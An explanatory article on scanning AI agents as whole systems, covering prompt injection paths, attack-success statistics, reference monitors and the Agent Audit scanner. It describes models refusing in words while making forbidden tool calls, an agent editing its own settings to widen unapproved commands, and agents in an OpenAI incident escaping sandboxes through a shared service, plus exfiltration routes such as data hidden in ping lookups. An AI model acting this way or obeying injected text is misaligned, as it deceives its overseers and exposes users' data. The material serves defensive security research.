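# Whole-agent security scanning: checking an AI agent as a system of connected parts

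## What a whole-agent scan examines

A whole-agent security scan examines an AI agent as one connected system. In an agent, an AI model works on a task by calling tools, usually in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then chooses again. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. That request can lead the agent to search the user's email, retrieve several messages and write to local storage.

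A whole-agent scan lists an agent's parts, works out how they connect, reports which parts and combinations are dangerous, and recommends changes. Developers already test models in isolation and scan ordinary software for known vulnerabilities, but both practices can miss harm that arises when a sound model and sound tools work together. Several products and research prototypes now do some of this work, but none yet covers a whole agent and everything it interacts with.

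### The parts of an agent

An employee at a small company might ask an AI assistant to read a supplier's new price list on the web, compare the prices with the contract in a private folder, and message the result to a colleague.

The model is the trained language model that reads text and produces the next step, either words or a request to call a tool. The system prompt is the text that the developer puts ahead of every task, describing the assistant's job and usually including some prohibitions. The harness is the software around both that manages prompts, tool calls, memory and permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, assigns everything except the model's reasoning to the harness. When the model outputs a request for the contract, the harness opens the file and adds its text to the model's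 input. The agent's actions pass through the harness, so it is also a natural place to log or stop them.

A tool is a function that the model can call to read data or to act. The assistant's tools are a web reader, a private-file reader and a message sender. Many agents get their tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic created and describes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The protocol's documentation mentions servers for files, databases, calendars and team chat, and it lets the model decide when to call a tool. The model decides partly by using ordinary-language descriptions that the server supplies. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore treats a server as more than an installed package, because its tool names, descriptions and lists of accepted inputs directly affect what the agent plans to do.

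A skill is a folder that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. According to Agent Skills' *What are skills*, the folder must contain one instruction file and may also hold executable code, templates and reference documents. At startup the agent loads only each skill's name and description, so a reviewer who reads only those sees very little of what the agent may later follow or run.

Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one step or session to the next. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens it uses to access other services. The execution environment is the machine, container or cloud service where its actions run, including the files and network access available there. Credentials and the execution environment largely determine how much damage a failure can do. The Frontier Model Forum compares the same attack on two agents. The attack does limited damage in a tightly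 isolated agent with narrow tool permissions, but it could lead to stolen data or unauthorised system changes in an agent with broad access to files and stored credentials.

Other authors divide an agent differently, and no standard list of parts exists yet. A scanner checks only the parts on its designers' list, so if they left out memory, it will miss any flaws there.

### Connections and the boundary

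*Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) defines an agent for security purposes as a "compound system with interconnected elements" that work together towards goals, including at least one foundation language model. The paper rejects a definition based on behaviour, such as planning, acting and remembering, because it would include a program trained to play Atari games, whose risks are quite different. A definition based on algorithms or sophistication would be hard to keep up to date. Defining an agent by its parts directs the analyst to the individual elements and the connections between them, and treats the security of the whole as emerging from both.

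This definition lets an analyst reuse what security engineers already know about databases or access tokens, and add a new kind of part without starting again. But it contains no rule for combining judgements about elements and connections into a judgement about the agent, which is where most of the technical difficulty lies.

Nichols and colleagues also point out that the analysis needs a boundary. It cannot cover the entire environment or every other agent that this one might meet. The boundary can be hard to place. A stranger wrote the supplier's price list, but the assistant reasons from it during the task, so it is unclear whether the supplier's website is part of the system. Nichols and colleagues suggest that nested boundaries may be necessary, with different levels of trust for sub-agents, other agents under the user's control, the agent's picture of its environment, and unknown agents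 outside. For the purchasing assistant, a scan might read all the code and settings that the company controls, check only the access rules of its chat service, and assume that anything on the open web could be hostile.

Split ownership also limits what a scan can examine. *Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 discussion paper by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore and FAR.AI, a research organisation, describes a common arrangement in which one company builds the model, another supplies the service for building and running agents, and a third uses the finished agent on its own data. No single party in that chain can guarantee the security of the system. Customers of a hosted service often cannot inspect the model. In practice, a scan covers only the parts the scanner can access, and a useful report lists them.

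### Three harmless tools

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that prompt injection works because the user's request and the content of a web page end up in the same sequence of tokens, and a language model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone talks a model into producing embarrassing or forbidden output. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model vendor, even though it puts their own users' data at risk.

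The word "wrongly" in the definition is hard for scanners to apply, because agents often should follow instructions they find along the way. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, for example, so a scanner that flagged every imperative sentence in outside content would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarise a report in a bug tracker, finds that the bug depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new text came from and how far it changes the task.

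Now suppose that someone has hidden an instruction in the supplier's page for any AI assistant to look up the company's salary file and send it to an outside address. The web reader fetches the page, and the harness adds the text to the model's input. The model treats the instruction as part of its task and requests the salary file, which the file reader has permission to open. The model then requests a message, and the message sender delivers it, so the file reaches the outside address without any tool malfunctioning.

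Security engineers describe such a path in terms of sources, where untrusted or private data enters, and sinks, which are operations where that data can do harm. The attack has two sources, the web page containing the hostile instruction and the private folder, and both lead to one sink, the message sender. *Securing Agentic AI* gives a similar example, in which an attacker hides a line in a company wiki page about setting up laptops, and a personnel chatbot later emails the payroll file to an outsider. The firewall does not detect the attack because the chatbot uses a legitimate email tool with valid credentials.

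The "lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in one agent. A single tool can provide all three. He cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes. The three can also be split between agents. In a case Willison records from Google's programming environment Antigravity, the security firm PromptArmor put instructions in one-pixel type on a web page. The model collected credentials and code from the user's workspace and sent them out through a separate browser agent.

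The trifecta is a condition for data theft, and a scanner can test for it without running the agent. Finding it doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, since the model may ignore a hidden instruction. The test also doesn't cover every harm. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can delete files is dangerous even if it can't send anything out.

Scoring each tool separately doesn't account for how the tools are connected. Suppose a scanner grades each tool from 0 to 10 and gives the web reader 2, the file reader 3 and the message sender 2, for a total of 7. The company then splits the work between two agents, one that only reads the web and one that reads files and sends messages, and lets nothing pass between them. The hostile page can no longer reach the agent that reads the files, but the total is still 7. If the company later gives both agents a shared memory, the path may open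 again, and the total still doesn't change. Taking the highest score instead of the sum gives 3 in all three cases.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, puts the point in mathematical form. He describes a system by its capabilities and by rules of the form (*S*, *T*): once every capability in the set *S* is present, the capabilities in *T* become available too. To find everything a system can reach, start with the capabilities it has, apply each rule whose conditions hold, add the results, and repeat until nothing changes. The final set is the closure. For the assistant the relevant rule is

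{read web pages, read private files, send messages} → {leak private files}.

The rule applies, and the closure contains a leak, only when all three abilities are present. Spera's theorem shows that just two agents may reach a forbidden capability by combining what they have, even if neither can reach it alone.

An ordinary graph cannot express such a rule, because an arrow from one capability to another means that the first alone is enough for the second. An arrow from "send messages" to "leak private files" would mark every agent that can send a message as able to leak files, but leaving it out would hide the danger. The usual remedy is to add an artificial node that stands for "all three together".

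Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) discusses related software engineering research on features that work alone but conflict when combined, and on faults that appear only under particular combinations of settings. Spera examined 900 recorded tool-use sequences from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% contained a step that depended on several earlier capabilities at once (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). Those benchmarks contain ordinary tasks, so the figure measures how common joint dependencies are, not how often they are dangerous. The theorem also assumes the rules are known. For a real agent, someone has to discover them, and Spera lists learning them from activity logs as an open problem.

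### The four steps of a scan

A scan begins by listing the agent's parts. Software companies already keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages and versions inside a product. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an equivalent for agents that also covers model weights and fine-tuning data, whose behaviour a version number doesn't fully describe; system prompts and starting memory, which aren't part of any software package; and MCP servers, which can feed new instructions to the agent while it runs. The inventory in *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) also records what the agent has authority to do, including its approval steps and the scope of its credentials. A list of dependencies may show that an agent includes a browser library, but not whether the agent can email outsiders without approval.

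Any such list goes out of date. For example, the survey's format can include a fingerprint of the agent's initial memory, which is useful on the first day but is little help in checking what the agent has stored since.

The scanner next maps how the parts connect. *AgentFlow* (2026) lists the relations to record: which agents can invoke which tools, which tools reach which resources, how memory passes information along, and which safeguards apply before high-impact actions. A scanner can use this map for taint analysis, which traces whether data from a source can reach a sink. It looks for toxic flows, combinations of tools that could carry untrusted instructions or private data to a harmful action. Matching code against known bad patterns misses problems in how parts connect. For example, according to guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a signature for SQL injection will not catch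 a broken chain of authorisation between several agents. Flaws in a tool chain, a sequence of calls in which one call's output or side effect enables the next, also need their own detection methods.

Then the scanner reports flaws. Each reported flaw is a finding, and a finding may concern one part or a path through several. For single parts, typical checks look like this:

| Part | One thing to check |
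|---|---|
| Model | Is the version in use the one that the developer tested? |
| System prompt | Does any safety rule exist only as a sentence here, with no code to enforce it? |
| Harness | Does it require a person's approval before an irreversible action? |
| Tools | Does the message sender accept any recipient at all? |
| MCP servers | Does a tool description contain hidden instructions? |
| Skills | Do the bundled scripts do anything that the description leaves out? |
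| Memory | Can text from a web page enter memory and return in a later task? |
| Credentials | Does a key open more than the task needs? |
| Execution environment | Can a program inside it contact any address on the internet? |

Existing products address some of these questions. *Agent Scan* (2026), a note on one scanner by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that the scanner finds locally installed MCP servers and skills and flags problems including toxic flows and passwords written directly into files. An empty report may mean that a scanner could not examine enough, and the documentation of agent-bom, an open-source scanner, warns that "incomplete evidence is not a clean result".

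The scan ends with recommendations. According to *Securing Agentic AI*, one of the main obstacles in the field is that security teams face so many recommendations that they struggle to tell which ones apply to their case. A scan can narrow the choice by tying each proposed change to a finding. Removing any one of the trifecta's three abilities breaks the path, though which one to remove depends on what the agent is for.

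### Static analysis, dynamic tests and accuracy

Scanners gather evidence in two ways. The first, static analysis, examines code, settings and descriptions without running the agent. It is safe and repeatable, and it can cover paths the agent has never taken. On the purchasing assistant, it would show that text from the web can reach a model that can open private files and send messages, but not how often the model would obey a hostile instruction in that text.

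A dynamic test runs the agent, often under attack, and observes what it does. The tester could insert a hostile instruction into a copy of the price list, put a fake salary file in the folder and watch the outgoing messages. If the agent sends the file out, the tester has reproduced the attack's effect and confirmed the finding. A test in which nothing happens is harder to interpret, because agents are not deterministic and the same input can lead to different actions. If an attack works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent, the probability that twenty tries all fail is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The tester needs roughly 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work. An attacker who can send thousands of messages will find it much sooner. Christodorescu and colleagues raise the same problem with defences that rely on the model's judgement, since a guard that is right 99%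 of the time leaves 1% for attackers to exploit.

Dynamic tests also need a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from real use. Nichols and colleagues consider this a key challenge, and they expect it to be much harder with generally capable agents than with narrow ones.

A scanner's precision is the share of its findings that are real, and its recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds. Suppose an agent has 10 real flaws and a scanner reports 12 findings, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. If its developers make it more sensitive, it may report 30 findings, of which 9 are real. Recall rises to 90%, but precision drops to 30%, and someone has to read through 21 false alarms instead of 6 to find three more flaws. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm those three flaws could do and whether reviewers will read through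 that many false alarms.

Precision is easier to measure than recall, because an expert can check the findings one by one. Measuring recall requires knowing how many flaws the agent has, which nobody knows for a working agent. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many the scanner catches, but this measures recall only for the kinds of flaw they planted.

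## One model tested alone and inside an agent: GPT-OSS-20B

The case for scanning whole agents rests partly on the claim that a model's behaviour on its own is a poor guide to its behaviour inside an agent. Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Mind the Gap* by attacking GPT-OSS-20B in both settings. GPT-OSS-20B is a fairly small OpenAI language model, with 20 billion parameters, that anyone can download.

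### The agent, the action graph and the attacks

The agent analysed sales for a shop on the e-commerce platform Shopify. It consisted of six smaller agents. One talked to the user, one managed report writing, and four specialists under the manager covered revenue, product performance, strategy and orders. Between them they could run Python code, search the web and search a knowledge base, and they had working memory and long-term memory.

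To see what happened inside the agent, the researchers built a tool called AgentSeer, which turns the log of a run into two linked graphs. In the action graph, each node is one call to the model, with its full input and output, and arrows show which later calls received information from it. The component graph shows the agents, tools and memories involved. Four ordinary requests, chosen to exercise every agent, tool and memory, produced 29 actions. The researchers then used each action as a point of attack, appending hostile text to the call's recorded input and looking at what the model produced next.

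The harmful goals came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The researchers picked 50 at random and kept the 38 that GPT-OSS-20B refused when asked directly. They tried to break those refusals with iterative refinement, in which a second model writes an attack, reads the target's answer and rewrites the attack. They allowed four rounds against the model alone. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks and also graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

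The method got past 15 of the 38 refusals (39.5%). Nine of the successful prompts used role play and six invoked authority. None of the attacks built on logical argument worked.

These attacks were jailbreaks, and an attack succeeded if the model wrote harmful text. No file left the system, and the model's output had no further effect because the researchers replayed recorded steps. The experiment therefore measures how easily the model can be jailbroken at different points in an agent, not how much damage would follow.

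### Two results and a missing control

The researchers first inserted the 15 winning prompts into the 29 recorded actions. The prompts succeeded 57% of the time on average when they appeared as a message from the user, 42% as a message from the AI itself, and 40% as the result of a tool call. Success rates varied much more between actions, from 13% to 87%. With only 15 prompts, each success changes an action's rate by almost seven points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

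They then took 15 of the 23 goals that the attack had failed to achieve against the model alone and reran the refinement inside each action, this time for five rounds and with the agent's context visible to the attacking model. Attacks succeeded in 46% of cases where the action ended in a tool call and 37% of other cases. Input length, which ranged from 2,000 to 5,500 tokens, made no visible difference. The paper calls these flaws "agentic-only" because every attack on the same goals had failed against the model alone.

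Both results lack a control. The 15 winning prompts were chosen because they had worked once on the bare model, and the paper doesn't report how often they would work there a second time, so the 57% has no clear baseline and may not be a drop at all. Prompts that had succeeded inside the agent lost 50–80% of their effectiveness when the researchers inserted them again at the same point, so repetition alone can account for a large fall.

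The "agentic-only" flaws have a similar problem. Refinement had failed on each of those goals in one run of four rounds on the bare model. Inside the agent, it got five rounds at each of 29 actions, or up to 145 tries per goal. Averaging over the actions doesn't fix this. Suppose refinement had a 40% chance of success against any goal in either setting. A first run on the bare model would succeed on about 40% of the goals, and a second would succeed on about 40% of the rest, which is roughly what the agent runs show. Real goals surely differ in difficulty, so this assumption favours the view that the flaws aren't specific to the agent. A second run on the bare model would have settled the question, but the paper doesn't describe one.

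The ranking of tools is also questionable. The paper calls handovers between agents the riskiest operation, with attack success rates of 67% and 60% for two of them, compared with 51% for running Python code. But the lowest rate it gives, 27%, is for a tool named as a handover to the order analyst, though the text describes it as knowledge retrieval.

In a companion paper, Wicaksono and colleagues repeated the work with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Tested alone, Gemini did worse than GPT-OSS-20B, with attacks succeeding on 22 of 44 goals (50%). Inside the same kind of assistant, the prompts that had worked on Gemini alone succeeded only 28% of the time as user messages, compared with 57% for GPT-OSS-20B, and never as tool results. A developer who chose between the models based on the bare-model test would have picked GPT-OSS-20B, which was weaker on most of the agent tests. Gemini did worse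 inside the agent when a bridging message led up to the attack, with a success rate of 53% compared with 40% for GPT-OSS-20B.

Testing one small model in one sales assistant can show that a model's resistance varies with its position in an agent, but not what the rates would be in other agents. GPT-OSS-20B also ran at its low reasoning setting, which the researchers chose partly because less reasoning may weaken a model's defences.

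### Stronger models in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a leading model. A 2026 workshop version by Wicaksono and colleagues kept the same two models and added a remedy. They used the weak points in the action graph to rewrite the agent's prompts, and the average success rate of transferred attacks on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 45.3% to 8.2%. Results from other groups are hard to compare with these. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) examined 22 studies that had attacked agents and published their materials, and found mostly single-agent set-ups and inconsistent measures.

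The closest work on stronger models compares their text with their tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models the role of an assistant in a regulated field such as pharmaceuticals or law. The requests, many of them jailbreaks, asked for off-limits data, and mock tools returned planted personal data. A fixed program checked every tool call against a list of forbidden ones and searched the final reply for a refusal. In one run, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also made forbidden calls to the tools that query clinical data and export documents.

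Even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation first, in 219 of about 4,500 runs the model refused in words but also made a forbidden call. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these runs may be less alarming than they sound, because the scoring uses the reply given after the tool calls end, so a model that looked up patient records and then declined to pass them on would count. Even then, a tester who read only the replies would have recorded a clean refusal, although the records had already entered the model's input.

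With a neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude called no tools at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11% to 24%. A model that looks safe because it rarely calls tools may therefore look less safe in an agent whose job requires it to call them.

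Anthropic's own tests of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave very different results in two agents. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card (the safety report published with the model) records a prompt injection attack that failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In an agent that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The set-ups differed in more than one way, so the figures don't isolate a cause, but no single score for the model would have described both results.

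### Treating the model as untrusted

If a model's resistance depends so much on its surroundings, developers might stop relying on it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, argues that they should. Operating systems are designed to limit what each program can do, since any program might misbehave, and the paper proposes treating the model the same way. The model may propose any action, but a separate piece of software, the reference monitor, checks each proposal against a written policy and permits or blocks it. The monitor, the policy, the operating system and the isolation around the agent form the trusted computing base, the part that has to work correctly for the whole system to be secure.

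Researchers spent years trying to make image classifiers resist doctored pictures, and attackers kept getting through. Attackers have so far kept getting past language models' defenses too, and the models can't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Unlike an image classifier, an agent has software around the model where developers can add a check. That check works whether the model has processed a hostile web page, made a mistake or developed harmful goals.

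Cartagena and Teixeira provide some support for this. They switched on a layer outside the model that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results. The six models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. But under the neutral prompt, personal data reached their replies less often, by 6 to 31 percentage points depending on the model.

The position paper's main evidence is eleven attacks on real AI products. In one, a hidden instruction in a code file made Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, read secret keys and send them out through the `ping` command, which can carry data in the internet address it looks up. Claude Code required human approval for many network commands but had `ping` on a list of commands that needed no approval. In another attack, a web page or document planted instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory, and the app then sent the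 user's later conversations to the attacker's server. A third made the coding agent Amp edit its own settings file to extend the list of commands it could run without approval.

The paper identifies which of five established security principles each attack violated. Its summary table and written descriptions differ on three of the attacks, so this section includes both counts.

| Principle | What it requires | Violations in the paper's table | Violations in its descriptions |
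|---|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data moves only where the policy allows | 11 | 11 |
| Least privilege | Each part has only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | A check covers every request, with no way round it | 3 | 4 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the parts that enforce the rules | 2 | 3 |
| Allowance for human error | The design survives careless approvals and wrong settings | 2 | 1 |

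The full score for information flow is partly due to how the sample was collected. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Embrace The Red, a blog by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that is also listed as an author affiliation on the paper. Most of those ten involve getting private data out of an AI product, so information flow was likely to score highest. The figures don't show how often each principle fails in agents generally.

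These weaknesses suggest what a scanner should look for, and it could find several of them without running anything: `ping` on a list of commands that need no approval, a settings file that the agent can write to, or a memory that accepts text from web pages. But the paper argues for enforcement, which a scan doesn't provide. A scan can report that a monitor is missing or can be bypassed, but someone still has to build the monitor and write its policy. Two of the harder parts of that work are still open research problems: turning ordinary-language wishes into exact permissions, and tracking private data through a model that blends all its inputs.

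### Whether a robust model would be enough

Many developers would rather improve the model than add controls outside it. The position paper concedes that defences in the model can stop a large share of attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort, slow the agent down and make it less useful. For example, a strict policy may stop an agent from following a helpful link that nobody foresaw.

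The authors reply that a defence inside the model makes permission depend on the model's interpretation. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, and the model may misread them. Its behaviour can also vary between runs, and even a model set to always give the same output for the same input may fail when an attacker changes the input. Adding a second model as a guard helps, but researchers have already built attacks that get past both models. By contrast, people can read an explicit rule, check it against a specification, and tighten it without allowing anything it used to block.

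The point about ambiguity is weaker, because whoever writes the policy starts from the same ambiguous wishes. The paper acknowledges that nobody can yet verify that a policy captures what people meant. The point about variation is harder to answer, and testers can measure the variation.

The paper also discusses the opposite worry, that capable models will break out of containment. In one incident, OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some safeguards switched off. Agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and get around network restrictions. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. The paper blames incomplete containment, because the package service could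 make internet requests on the agents' behalf and agents that were supposed to be isolated could all write to it. Inspecting each sandbox separately could easily have missed this flaw, since it was in a service the sandboxes shared.

### One attempt and many

The more tries an attacker gets, the less a developer can rely on a robust model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2% success rate, a single test will almost always miss the problem, but an attacker who tries 50 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. An attacker may get 50 tries with little effort, because 50 people's agents may read the same hostile web page.

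In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how repeated attempts affected the success of attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces in which an agent doing a legitimate task encounters text written to divert it. The five malicious tasks ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to sending out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25 attempts at each task.

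The formula predicts almost 100%. Results for later models also fall short of the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at one, ten and a hundred attempts from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and the Opus 4.6 system card gives results for up to 200 attempts.

| Agent's model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula's prediction |
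|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |

The likely reason is that the average combines easy and hard cases. If one malicious task always succeeds and another succeeds 2% of the time, their average success rate on one attempt is 51%. After 25 attempts, the easy task is still at 100% and the hard one has reached about 40%, for an average of 70%. Putting 51% into the formula would give a figure close to 100%. The formula works for one attack repeated on one path under the same conditions, but overstates the danger when applied to an average over many attacks or paths.

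Real attackers also learn from their failures, which the formula ignores. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks aimed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using some of the tasks in one simulated workplace, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81%, so a tester who used only the published attacks would have reported that the agent was fairly safe. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

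CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a much larger trial in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but that would be likely even for a model that rarely fails. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and one that failed once in 10,000 attempts would still have about an 85% chance of failing at least once. The differences between models were large and are more useful to a buyer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse, so a tester with a limited budget might do well to start with attacks that have beaten a strong model.

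These numbers are much better for newer models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Attacks on the model's browser agents failed in all 129 test scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on a similar outside test.

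The case for relying on the model is therefore stronger than it was in May 2026, when the position paper first appeared, but it isn't conclusive. Zero successes in 129 independent trials would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.3%, slightly more than the rate that gave an attacker a 64% chance over 50 tries. A rate that low may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for someone to check, but it is much harder to accept for one that can make payments unsupervised.

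### What a model test adds to a scan

A static scan shows that a path exists, and a dynamic test estimates how often the model follows it. Suppose two companies run the purchasing assistant with the same tools but different models, and a hostile price list causes the assistant to leak the salary file 20% of the time with one model and 0.1% with the other. Their static reports would be identical. Over 50 independent encounters with such a list, the first company is almost certain to leak the file, while the second has about a 5% chance. The path is worth closing at both companies, but doing so is more urgent for the first. If either company restricts the message sender to colleagues' addresses, the file can no longer go directly to an outsider, even if the model follows the hostile instructions every time.

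Tests of this kind don't always need the whole agent. *Breaking Agent Backbones*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, isolates single moments in an agent's work when a weakness in the model could do harm, and attacks the model at those moments. The study compared 34 models on a benchmark based on 194,331 attacks contributed by the public. Models with better reasoning were more secure, but larger models were not. If that pattern holds for GPT-OSS-20B, its low reasoning setting probably weakened it more than its size did.

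A dynamic test result applies only to one version of the model, one system prompt and one set of attacks, and a small change to any of them can make it obsolete. When Cartagena and Teixeira changed only a few sentences at the end of the system prompt, the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden call rose from 16% to 73%.

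## Scanning an agent's code and settings: Agent Audit and ClawAudit

Programmers have static analysers for ordinary software. Bandit looks for risky patterns in Python code, Semgrep does the same for more than 30 languages, and GitHub's CodeQL lets an analyst query a program's structure like a database. Their standard rules cover little that is specific to agents, such as system prompts and MCP servers.

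Two research tools from 2026 add such rules. Agent Audit reads the Python code and configuration files that developers write to build an agent. ClawAudit reads the harness of OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers.

### Agent Audit's four scanners

Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Audit* that many security failures begin in the software around the model. Their tool doesn't test the model. It sorts a project's files by type and passes them to four scanners, which run in parallel.

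The code scanner parses Python files and looks for dangerous operations that outside text can reach. It also looks for places where the code inserts a user's text into the system prompt, because the model then receives that text as if the developer had written it.

The secrets scanner searches every file for passwords and keys, using more than 40 text patterns. Much of what looks like a key is a placeholder, so the scanner also measures how random the text is, using Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of the text made up of character *i*. A row of twelve x's has an entropy of 0 bits per character, and a twelve-character key with no repeated characters has about 3.6. But the placeholder `YOUR_API_KEY` has 3.3, so entropy alone would barely distinguish it from a real key. The scanner therefore also checks for known placeholders and assigns lower confidence to matches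 in test files or examples.

The settings scanner reads MCP configuration files in nine formats, including Claude Desktop's and the code editor Cursor's. It flags servers that can reach the whole file system, come from an unverified source or lack authentication. Other rules look for tampering, such as hidden instructions in a tool's description, or two servers with tools of the same name, where one server may receive calls meant for the other. A separate command connects to a running MCP server and reads its tool descriptions without calling any tool. It compares tool names by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, which is one for `send_mail` and `send_mai1`.

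The privilege scanner looks for background processes with excessive rights, administrator commands that need no password, access to the system's credential store, and programs that start outside a sandbox.

A rule engine then merges the results, removes duplicates and gives each finding a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues report that scanning about 22,000 lines takes 0.87 seconds, which is fast enough to run the scan on every change to the code. A team with a large backlog can save its current findings as a baseline and then see only new ones.

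### The rules and OWASP's ten categories

Agent Audit's 57 rules follow a list by OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for ranking common flaws in web applications. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list in December 2025, and OWASP credits more than 100 contributors. The launch post includes a real incident for six of the ten categories. Its example of a hijacked goal is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data.

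The table shows how many rules Agent Audit has in each category. The counts come from the conference version of *Agent Audit*, by Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), and most of the examples come from the project's code page, *agent-audit*.

| OWASP category | Rules | Examples of what Agent Audit flags |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | 6 | User text in the system prompt; hidden instructions in a tool description |
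| Tool misuse | 9 | A tool's input reaches a system command without validation |
| Identity and privilege abuse | 9 | A background process with excessive rights; more than ten MCP servers |
| Supply chain | 10 | An MCP server from an unverified source; tools that have changed since the last review |
| Unexpected code execution | 3 | A tool runs text as code with no sandbox |
| Memory and context poisoning | 2 | Unchecked text goes into the database that serves as the agent's memory |
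| Insecure communication between agents | 1 | Agents exchange messages over an unencrypted connection |
| Cascading failures | 3 | The agent has no limit on its number of steps |
| Exploitation of human trust | 7 | A critical operation needs no human approval |
| Rogue agents | 3 | Nobody can stop the agent, or nobody monitors it |

These add up to 53 rules, and four more apply across categories. The project advertises coverage of all ten categories, but having a rule in a category may address only part of the risk. Under exploitation of human trust, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe polished explanations that mislead people into approving harmful actions. Agent Audit can check that an approval step exists, but this attack works by persuading the person to approve. Similarly, OWASP uses "rogue agents" to mean agents that conceal what they do or act on their own, and a code scanner can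 only report that an off switch or a monitor is missing.

### Taint analysis and confidence scores

Suppose the purchasing assistant has a tool for adding up prices:

```python
@tool
def total(expression: str):
    return eval(expression)
```

The `eval` function runs whatever Python code it receives. If malicious instructions in a price list lead the model to pass in code other than a sum, the tool could delete files.

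Agent Audit's taint analysis finds this in four steps. It first marks the sources, which include a function's parameters, a model's replies and data from web requests. It then builds a graph of how values pass between variables inside the function. Next it looks for sanitisers, operations that make a value safe. Finally it searches the graph from each source for a path to a sink, such as an operation that runs code, starts a program or queries a database. In `total`, the parameter `expression` is the source, `eval` is the sink, and there is no sanitiser between them.

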